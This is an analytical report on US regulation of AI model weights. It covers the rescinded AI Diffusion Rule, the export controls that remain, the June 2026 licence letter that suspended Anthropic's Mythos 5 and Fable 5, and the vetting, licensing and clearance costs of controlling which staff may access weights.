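| Main concern | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Confidentiality |
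| Shared hardware | Not for storing weights | Allowed with proper separation |
| Outgoing data | A cap on every interface to the weights | Only approved connections, but no cap |
| Staff | Vetting plan, specific exclusions and an insider-threat program | Screening before access, and protection when staff leave or move |
| Who checks | An accredited outside assessor, every year | Usually the contractor itself, while CMMC's second phase is suspended |

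Paragraph 15 is the most useful part for a security lead today. It addresses several weaknesses of SP 800-171 on a GPU cluster, above all the lack of a limit on how much data can leave through an approved connection. A company could adopt the output caps and dedicated storage voluntarily.

The three paragraphs were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, eight months after the licence requirement. Perkins Coie said the delay was meant to give recipients time to put the measures in place. The delay also meant that companies could have sent weights abroad under the exception before these protections were compulsory.

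### API access and weights kept at home

The rule controlled possession of the weights, but BIS stated that it imposed no new restrictions on using even the most advanced models through apps or APIs. A Polish bank that could not obtain a copy of weights C could still query the model on a server in the United States, or on one in Poland if an American company ran it. The conditions for approved data centres also allowed them to offer API access, and BIS indicated that it would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

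This limit was sensible because the company keeps the weights and can still cut off a customer. However, customers could use the model's outputs to train an imitation. The note on data from other models might have brought the imitation under control, but only if BIS learned where the data came from.

The rule also set no general security standard for weights that stayed in the United States. Paragraph 14 came closest, because it refers to an approved company's data centres without expressly limiting this to foreign ones. The paragraph is better read as excluding the domestic centres of an American company that sought approval to build abroad, since those centres need no export authorisation. The law behind the rule gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers, which would be a weak basis for regulating how a company secures its data centres at home.

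The owner of weights C would therefore have needed guards, outside assessors and output caps for a copy in Dublin, but not for the identical copy in California. A foreign intelligence service could have tried to steal the California copy instead.

### Objections to the rule

The number of training operations is an imperfect measure of danger because it reflects how much computation went into a model, not what the model learned. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts make weapons. Such a model might need far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, while a general model well above that threshold might be mediocre at chemistry. BIS also admitted that some models below the threshold had shown "concerning capabilities".

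BIS replied that the operation count was a reasonable proxy and that it would consider better measures as they became available. One good practical reason for using it is that a developer can count operations before it has a model to test, whereas tests of dangerous capabilities come later and their results may depend on who runs them. But the count has become more complicated as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and on data from other models, which weakens the argument that it gives companies a clear answer. An operation threshold works better for deciding which models to examine closely than for settling which weights are dangerous.

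Wiley reported considerable criticism from allies and industry leaders, who said the rule could weaken competitiveness and innovation. The Commerce Department made similar complaints when it announced the rescission. According to the risk-analysis firm Kharon, the department said the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes it as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Perkins Coie had already suggested that the rule's controls and exceptions were the most complex BIS had ever issued.

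The complaint about complexity is hard to dispute, since the preamble and the regulation differ on how to treat allies. The complaint about the burden applies more to the chip controls than to the weights. Perkins Coie estimated that no existing model was over the threshold. Companies from the 18 listed destinations could receive weights without a licence, and customers elsewhere could still use the models through an API. The other countries lost the chance for their own companies to hold a copy. This would matter most to a government that did not want to depend on an American company for an important technology, and the rule offered such a government little.

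The exclusion of published weights looks like the rule's largest gap. The owner of weights C needed a licence to give one copy to a bank in Warsaw, but could have published the file to everyone, including the Chinese military, without asking BIS. Supplement no. 10 stated that nothing in it prevented intentional publication.

BIS defended the exclusion mainly by citing the state of open-weight models at the time. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the best were less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks "for now". For example, small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had used open-weight models to build many of the leading translation tools. Companies that spend heavily on training also have a commercial reason not to give the weights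 away.

That defence would have weakened as open-weight models improved. The exclusion for weaker closed-weight models made the rule depend even more on open-weight models, because it compared closed-weight models with the best open-weight model published anywhere in the world. If a Chinese developer had released a sufficiently capable model, American companies could have exported closed-weight models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the Chinese one. BIS could defend this as realistic, since there is little point in guarding what an adversary can download. But it also let foreign developers narrow the American control by publishing their own models.

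## Export control after the rescission: remaining rules and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the export regulations for 22 months, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. The Commerce Department announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule 18 months later. This BIS interim final rule (one that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments) took effect on 19 November 2026.

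ECCN 4E091, the entry for advanced weights, stayed on the control list until November 2026. A company that exported such weights in early 2026 was therefore relying on a promise of non-enforcement that officials could have withdrawn. Some accounts give only an earlier date for the rule's rescission. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes lasting uncertainty about parts of the rule that had codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance.

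### Why the rule ended, and what replaced it

In May 2025 the Commerce Department justified the rescission by saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). That complaint was mainly about the chip controls and barely concerned model weights.

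In November 2026 BIS issued a rule, again about chips, to stop companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries from renting, through data centres elsewhere, computing power that they cannot freely import as hardware. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to such companies. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses chips and servers but does not mention weights.

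The repeal removed ECCN 4E091. Morrison Foerster list it among the deleted provisions, along with several licence exceptions. BIS kept a few parts of the January 2025 rule, such as an exception for manufacturing advanced chips. The new rule's summary lists four groups of changes, none of which is a new control on weights.

The rescission removed both the licence requirement and the security conditions for the owner of weights C, the frontier model that a company trained for itself. BIS had made guards, outside assessors and output caps conditions of a licence exception, which the owner no longer needs because the licence requirement is gone. The owner can now copy the weights to a data centre in Dublin without meeting those conditions.

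### Controls that still reach weights

Weights that no entry on the control list names are still subject to the export regulations. They fall into a residual class called EAR99, and exporters can send items in that class to most destinations without a licence. The owner of weights C can therefore sell a copy to a bank in Warsaw, a sale for which BIS would have presumptively denied a licence under the January 2025 rule. As the regulations are written, it could even sell a copy to a private company in China, if the buyer was on no restricted list and the seller had no reason to expect a prohibited use.

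A few specialised models might still fall under another entry. For example, BIS controls some software specially designed or modified for conducting cyberattacks. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking is hard to fit into that entry.

The remaining controls mostly depend on who will receive the weights and what they will do with them.

| Control | When it applies | Effect on weights |
|---|---|---|
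| Weapons end uses (sections 744.2 to 744.4 of the EAR) | The exporter knows that the item will help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles | Can cover any weights subject to the EAR |
| Military end uses (section 744.21) | The recipient or use is military, in certain countries | Covers any weights for Russia or Belarus, but for China only a list of items that does not name weights |
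| Military-intelligence end uses (section 744.22) | The recipient or use is connected with military intelligence, in countries that include China, Russia and Venezuela | Can cover any weights subject to the EAR |
| Support by Americans (section 744.6) | An American knowingly helps with weapons or military-intelligence end uses | Covers services too, such as fine-tuning a model, even if no file changes hands |
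| Entity List | BIS has put the recipient on its list of restricted parties | Usually covers any weights subject to the EAR |
| Arms-export rules | The weights contain technical data about defence articles | Covers transfers abroad and to foreign persons in the United States |

Under the EAR, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true, so it can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. But a careful front company may give no warning signs, and a seller has few ways to see what a buyer does with weights on the buyer's own machines.

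When BIS announced the rescission in May 2025, it also warned, in a policy statement on AI training, that existing controls could require a licence when someone knows that a model will be used for weapons or military intelligence. The warning covered people who supply chips to a cloud company that trains such a model for a Chinese customer, and Americans who help with the training. The statement is mainly about chips and services, but it matters to a developer whose engineers advise foreign customers on fine-tuning, because their advice could need a licence even if the developer never transfers the weights.

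The State Department's arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, protect technical data, such as the information needed to design or build a missile. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the political scientist Andrew Reddie (2026) lists these rules among the authorities that could apply to AI. A general-purpose model does not become technical data because soldiers use it. Weights A or B are more likely to count as technical data if the laboratory or contractor trained them on missile drawings. Whether they do depends on whether someone could recover the drawings from the finished weights, the same unsettled question as under the CUI program.

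Under section 734.18 of the EAR, storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the owner secures it with end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards and does not intentionally store it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. An encrypted backup of the weights in Frankfurt can meet these terms, but a copy used to run the model there cannot, because the server has to decrypt it.

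### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. Several sections of the export regulations let it "inform" an exporter that it needs a licence for a particular item, recipient or transaction. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation.

BIS has used these letters mostly for chips and chipmaking equipment. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) mentions letters to the chip designer Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China. According to Just Security, such letters usually concern specific counterparties and stay confidential, and they often come before a broader public restriction.

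A letter can impose a licence requirement without a computing threshold or an entry on the control list. An owner of unlisted weights may therefore go from having no licence obligations to having a worldwide one within a day, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had launched two closely related models on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was especially good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the company intended it for government bodies and selected businesses. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had additional safeguards.

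At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country of either model, including any release to a foreign person in the United States. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online portal, it faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

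The requirement covered foreign customers everywhere and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood it as an order to suspend all foreign access. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. A US official confirmed the next day that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

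The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. The government was worried about a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards and its possible use in cyberattacks. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions.

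The government did not publish the technical evidence behind the order, so outsiders could not tell which account was right. Anthropic was in a separate legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This led some observers to suspect that the government had singled Anthropic out, but it doesn't prove that the security concern was insincere.

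### The authorities behind the letter

The letter became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it. It cited two authorities, and both have problems.

Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One example it gives is informing a person that a licence is required, which supports Commerce's method. However, the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

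The second authority was section 744.22 of the EAR, the military-intelligence control. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or serve a military-intelligence purpose. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this an odd choice, because the section concerns a defined set of countries while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also did not identify the military-intelligence uses it was meant to prevent, and the House members asked for the factual basis.

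The government's best reply is that section 744.22 also covers diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account under a Canadian name, or a customer in a friendly country could pass on its access. If Anthropic cannot tell such customers from others, a ban limited to the countries the section covers might not work. This explains a broad order better than a total one, because Anthropic could presumably establish who worked for a large corporate customer. The government accepted this two weeks later.

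### Partial release and lifting

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that there were now enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter removed the licence requirement for the organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Reddie describes the named organisations as major American companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the change.

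Mythos 5, the stronger model, therefore came back first, while Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, stayed offline. This order makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who could access the models. Anthropic had always intended Mythos 5 for a limited group, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter also mentions an evaluation of "diversion risks" and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. It does not elaborate on the promise.

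On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, ending restrictions that had lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which covers exports, re-exports, transfers within foreign countries and releases to foreign persons in the United States. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and began restoring access on 1 July.

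| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 18 June | Four House members question its legal basis |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce frees Mythos 5 for named partners |
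| 30 June | Commerce lifts the requirement for both models |

### Handing over the weights

A company that sends its weights to another country exports them, whatever kind of file they are. It is slightly less certain whether sharing them with a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code.

Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay treat weights as technology. The essay argues that weights and architecture together make up the whole working model, so giving a foreign engineer access to the weights is probably a release. ECCN 4E091 supported this view because the "E" placed weights in the control list's technology group. Now that the entry is gone, a company could argue that weights resemble object code, since machines run them and people can't read them. The argument has some merit,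 but a company would be unwise to rely on it without asking BIS.

A letter limited to the weights would have had little effect on ordinary users, who never receive them, and no one with an account would have lost access to Fable 5. It would mainly have restricted transfers to other companies and the work of some of Anthropic's own staff. That would have been the safest reading legally.

### Answering a prompt

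A customer who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets back text. The weights, architecture and source code stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The government has to show that this exchange exports something in order to require a licence for it.

BIS's past position makes that difficult. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It also advised several times that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on a US server, as long as they cannot download it and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. A hosted chatbot closely fits that description. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) sets out the history of BIS's advice.

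Another weakness in the argument for foreign nationals inside the United States is that a release has to reveal technology, and someone who asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet formula learns almost nothing about how the model works. When BIS revised the definition of a release in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item does not necessarily reveal technology, and that theoretical or potential access does not count as a release.

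The House also seems to have thought that existing law left a gap. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if remote use already counted as an export, though passage by one chamber doesn't settle what the present law means.

Commerce nevertheless appears to have adopted the broader reading. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick first decided that trusted partners could "access" Mythos 5 and then, "accordingly", lifted the licence requirement for exporting the model to them. Anthropic had little reason to test a narrower reading by keeping its service open to foreigners, because it would have risked prosecution if that reading was wrong.

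The November 2026 rule suggests that BIS still saw some limit. To address the remote use of chips, BIS attached a licence requirement to the physical chips, based on what the exporter knows about their future use, rather than declaring remote use an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable claims in the same rule about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements, so the agency may be moving towards a broader view.

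### The government's best argument

The government has a stronger case if it applies export controls to the model's outputs instead of the model itself. The EAR defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using controlled items, among other activities. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could meet this definition, such as instructions that help someone develop controlled software for cyberattacks. The user receives the answer, so the company has clearly released it. Export law clearly could apply if an engineer emailed the same instructions to a foreign customer.

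This argument supports a narrower order than the one Commerce issued. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter named the two models but did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. The answers a customer would get from the model do not exist yet, so a ban on access to the model is a ban on potential access to technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Nearly all of the blocked answers would have been unrelated to controlled items.

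To justify a complete ban, the government would have to argue that no narrower measure would work. That argument depends on how well Anthropic's filters performed. If they reliably stopped dangerous answers, the company could keep serving everyone else, but if they failed often enough, any foreign account could become a source of controlled technology. The two sides disputed the filters' performance, and the government did not document it in public.

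Another argument is that someone with access to a model can slowly acquire it through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training a second model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have copied its models' abilities in this way.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the original source code. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make chatbot access one. This argument is persuasive for ordinary users but weaker for a customer who has sent millions of systematic queries. However, a company can detect and block that customer without shutting out every foreigner.

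Commerce might have avoided some of these problems by using section 744.6, which restricts Americans' support for military-intelligence and weapons end uses. The section covers services, so the government would not need to show that a prompt and its answer are an export. But it concerns support for particular dangerous uses and users, so it would be a poor basis for barring a Canadian law office.

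Sanctions law is another possible basis for the June order, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But the statute behind most sanctions bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a user's text might well qualify. The Harvard essay finds that no single body of law squarely supports the order.

### Free speech and the lawsuit

Requiring an export licence for weights may also raise a First Amendment problem, because courts are highly suspicious of rules that make people get the government's permission before they speak. Whether weights count as speech is unclear. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since nobody writes them by hand or reads them to learn what another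 person thinks.

The model's answers are easier to defend as protected speech than its weights are, because people read the answers and a customer may claim a right to receive information. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though the weights' status as speech is uncertain. Courts have generally expected systems for licensing speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge. The June letter had no published criteria for getting a licence and no deadline for a decision.

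Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The legal technology company, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. HSF Kramer reports that Legion's teams in Canada had lost access. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the models were informational materials.

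Legion had a difficult case because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that BIS acted outside its legal authority or violated the Constitution, not just that it weighed the evidence badly.

Commerce lifted the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, so the judge had no order left to vacate. Courts normally dismiss a case at that point, unless the same dispute is likely to recur and end before a court can decide it. There appears to be no reported ruling in Legion's case. The next company to receive such a letter will probably face the same choice between an expensive shutdown and the risk of penalties.

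### What the letter left out

The 12 June letter restricted who could receive or use the two models. According to HEAL Security, it consisted of a licence requirement, an application procedure and a warning about penalties. It did not require Anthropic to improve the security of the weights. The shutdown may have cleared some copies from the memory of the servers that ran the models, but the files were otherwise no better protected the next day against an intruder already inside the company's network.

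BIS could have used its licensing power to ask for more security, and the January 2025 rule already contained a set of security conditions for weights. But Commerce restored access by withdrawing the licence requirement, first for the named partners and then for everyone. Any security terms therefore depended on Anthropic's commitments, and the government did not specify in its letters whether these covered theft of the weights.

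Reddie sees the episode as part of a shift from controlling weights, code and hardware towards controlling who uses AI and for what. That approach relies on the company holding the only copies. Anthropic could switch off every account within hours because all prompts went through its own servers. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen Mythos 5, it could have kept running its copy for the whole 18 days, while American companies and allied users who had followed the rules lost access.

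A security lead responsible for valuable weights should still prepare for a similar letter. The company would need to know quickly which employees and customers count as foreign persons and where it keeps copies of the weights abroad. It would also need a way to cut off some users without disconnecting all of them. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes this was an effort to comply. With that information, a company could keep its American customers online through a future order, but it would still have to protect the weights by other means.

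## Deciding who may have access, and the cost compared with clearances

Which employees may handle a company's model weights depends on which rules apply. The June 2026 letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from access, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out, but it did not restrict their American colleagues. The CUI rules could allow both groups access. A clearance requirement would exclude nearly all the foreign employees and make the Americans wait months for an investigation.

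### What officials learn about a person

Under the CUI program, access depends mainly on whether someone needs the information for authorised work. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a "lawful Government purpose" as any activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its own legal authority or that of bodies such as state and local police. An engineer who fine-tunes weights B for the Pentagon has such a purpose, but a colleague who wants to use a checkpoint in a commercial product does not. Anyone who shares the weights must also reasonably expect the recipient to understand the basics of handling them.

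None of this reveals much about an insider who is willing to steal. SP 800-171 requires contractors to screen people before giving them access but does not specify what to look for, so one company might order a thorough background check while another calls a former employer.

Under export control, the company also checks the person's citizenship and immigration status. This may identify people whom a foreign government could pressure through family at home, but citizenship is only a rough indicator of that risk. The deemed-export check won't detect an American citizen or green-card holder whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, because it ends once the company has confirmed the person's status.

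A clearance requires an investigation, and with rare exceptions, only US citizens are eligible. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their foreign contacts, travel, finances, criminal record and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then judge the results against 13 guidelines, which include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and financial problems.

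An investigation like this could reveal heavy debts or a business partner with ties to a foreign government. It is much less likely to identify someone with a clean record who decides to steal two years later. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held Top Secret clearances when they took classified files. The government now runs automated record checks on cleared people between investigations, which can detect an arrest or a bankruptcy but not a decision to steal that someone keeps private.

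### Licensing a foreign engineer

If weights need an export licence, the company has to go through the deemed-export procedure before it lets a foreign engineer handle them in the United States.

1. Establish whether the engineer is a foreign person, meaning anyone but a citizen, green-card holder or protected person. BIS includes students, tourists and diplomats, and someone who has worked in California on temporary visas for ten years still counts.
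2. Identify the country that counts, which is that of the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from BIS, an Indian citizen with permanent residency in the United Kingdom counts as British. If that person becomes a British citizen and keeps Indian citizenship, the later citizenship generally decides.
3. Check whether sending the same weights to that country would need a licence, and whether an exception applies.
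4. If a licence is necessary, get it before the engineer sees the weights.

The second step can produce odd results because it ignores family ties, which clearance investigators would ask about. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if all of the engineer's relatives still live in Beijing.

Each application may cover only one person, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returns applications that list several, according to its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The employer submits the engineer's passport, visa and work authorisation, a letter of explanation, a résumé and a technology control plan. The letter has to describe precisely what the engineer will do with the technology, and "for research purposes" is not enough. The résumé must cover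 education, jobs, research and any military service, and explain every gap.

BIS therefore learns far more about a foreign engineer who needs a licence than about an American colleague. It uses the information to judge the risk that the technology will reach an unauthorised user. Its policy is to approve the application if it finds no unacceptable risk and the employer agrees to the licence conditions.

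After the licence is approved, the engineer must certify in writing that they understand its terms, and the employer must report every year on the engineer's immigration and employment status. The licence lasts only while the engineer has a valid visa and permission to work. If the engineer gets a green card, the employer no longer needs a licence, even though a green card doesn't change the engineer's loyalties.

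In its technology control plan, the company has to explain how it will keep the technology from foreign colleagues who lack a licence. For weights, the obvious method is to let those colleagues submit jobs to the cluster but not read or copy the weight files. The company should also check its automated tools, because an engineer with no direct access could still tell a software agent to fetch a checkpoint.

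An employer that reserves all work on the weights for citizens as a precaution risks breaking discrimination law. Federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export law does not require employers to exclude green-card holders, so it does not justify excluding them. Federal law does not protect workers on temporary visas against citizenship-status discrimination, but it does protect them against discrimination by national origin.

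### Foreign staff under the January 2025 rule

The January 2025 rule exempted most visa holders at American AI companies from its worldwide licence requirement. Under section 742.6(a)(13), BIS waived the requirement for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or another favoured destination. An American company could therefore have given a Chinese engineer on a work visa access to controlled weights without applying for a licence under that section.

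The exemption in the binding regulation covers only permanent and regular employees of such companies, although the preamble describes it as covering "persons employed by" them. The definition of a permanent and regular employee comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not deemed reexports*. The person must be in a job that lasts at least a year, or be a long-term contract worker who works full time and exclusively for the company, under its direction, and has signed a nondisclosure certification. A summer intern or a consultant with several clients would not have qualified.

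BIS controlled ECCN 4E091 for regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons, and the exemption waived only the regional stability control. The anti-terrorism control applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an Iranian engineer on a visa would probably still have needed a licence.

The exemption made the rule much easier for American laboratories to comply with. It also meant that BIS would not have reviewed most of the foreign staff who worked with model weights at those laboratories, even though it would by default have refused a license to send a copy of the same weights to a Brazilian company. The rule's vetting conditions did not cover these staff either, because they applied to facilities abroad.

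### An example with 200 staff

Suppose 200 people at a company can currently read its weights. Of these, 120 are US citizens, 30 hold green cards and 50 hold temporary visas.

| Rule | Keep access on the first day | Could have access later |
|---|---|---|
| CUI Basic | 200 | 200 |
| CUI marked NOFORN | 120 | 150, if all the green-card holders become citizens |
| Export licence needed for every country | 150 | 200, if BIS approves 50 applications |
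| Clearance | Only those who already have one | 120, or 150 if all the green-card holders become citizens |

The CUI Basic figure assumes that all 200 people need the weights for the government's work. If 60 of them work only on the company's commercial products, the figure drops to 140. It could also drop if the weights are export-controlled, because the company would then have to apply both sets of rules.

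NOFORN excludes more people than export control does. Under the National Archives' definition, the marking bars anyone who is not a US citizen, including the 30 green-card holders. An agency that wanted to keep some of the foreign staff could choose a different limited dissemination control. One permits release to citizens of named countries, and another restricts the information to people or organisations on a list.

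The number of people who keep access under export control depends on which nationalities require a licence. If only people from China and other countries under a US arms embargo require one, and 20 of the visa holders come from those countries, 180 of the 200 people keep access on the first day. Under the January 2025 exemption, 193 would have kept it if five of the visa holders were summer interns and two of the permanent employees were Iranian. Now that BIS has removed ECCN 4E091, most or all of the 200 can handle ordinary commercial weights without a licence, unless the company receives an "is informed" letter.

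At most 120 people could get clearances, because some citizens will fail the investigation or decline to go through it. Temporary clearances could let some people start sooner. The government can also grant a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to classified information up to Secret, but this exception is for individuals and would not cover a team of 80.

The company also cannot decide on its own to have its staff cleared. A government body has to sponsor the company for classified work, and the company needs its own clearance, which involves a review of its foreign ownership. The owner of weights C has no government contract, so it would normally have no sponsor.

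The cheapest change under any of these rules is to reduce the number of people who can read the weights. If the company gave 25 citizens responsibility for the files and let the other 175 people work through controlled tools, a clearance requirement would disrupt it much less. But researchers often need to examine a model's internal values directly, and some of the best may be among the 80 who are not citizens.

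### How many AI researchers are foreign nationals

There appears to be no official count of foreign nationals at the leading American AI companies. People on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, according to the National Science Foundation. That share describes the supply of new researchers, and many of the visa holders later become permanent residents or citizens.

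The best-known estimate comes from MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute. It studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a major AI conference in 2022, using the country of each person's first degree as a proxy for origin. Of the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, about 38 percent earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

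Where someone studied does not establish their citizenship. A person who studied in Beijing may have been American for a decade, and a foreign national may have taken a first degree in Boston. Conference authors also include many academics and may differ from the people who train frontier models. Still, the estimate suggests that the example's 50 visa holders out of 200 are plausible, and that a citizens-only rule would exclude a substantial part of the research staff at many laboratories.

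### What a clearance costs

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations. In August 2025, it published the prices agencies will pay in the year starting October 2026 (DCSA 2025). The table uses the Pentagon's rates, which cover both the investigation and the decision on eligibility.

| Item | Figure | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Secret investigation (Tier 3) | $735 | Official price |
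| Top Secret investigation (Tier 5) | $6,240 | Official price |
| Continuous vetting | $94.80 a year | Official price |
| Extra work on foreign connections | $990 a case | Official price |
| Outside certification for CUI (CMMC Level 2) | $104,670 to $117,768 every three years | Estimate |

Top Secret investigations for the 120 citizens would cost $748,800, and Secret ones $88,200. The government normally pays for contractors' investigations, so the company would not pay either sum. CUI certification, at the top of the estimated range, would cost about $590 for each of the 200 staff. This excludes the cost of implementing the 110 requirements, which for a GPU cluster is likely to be far greater than the cost of the assessment.

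Waiting for a clearance costs more than the investigation. ClearanceJobs (2026), a site for people in cleared jobs, reported that in the last quarter of 2025 a Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 227 days and a Secret clearance took 156, based on DCSA's figures for the fastest 90 percent of cases. A later ClearanceJobs report put the times at 243 and 197 days.

The investigation took 97 of the 243 days, and the decision that followed took 126. Hiring more investigators would therefore not remove the longest part of the wait.

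Official progress reports can make clearances look faster because they often cover only one stage. PAC, the council that oversees reform of federal vetting, announced the fastest investigations in more than a decade in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), with averages of 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret by the end of March 2026. Those figures leave out the time before and after the investigation, and they cover all DCSA investigations, not just those of contractors' employees.

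The backlog has also shrunk. Overbaugh (2026) told the House oversight committee in written testimony that DCSA had about 100,000 initial investigations open in January 2026, the fewest ever, after a 65 percent fall. ClearanceJobs later reported that the number was rising again because demand had increased since February. Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026).

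All these times should be read with some caution. GAO checked data that agencies had sent to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and found that 86 percent of the timeliness figures it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. It has also found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance generally lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

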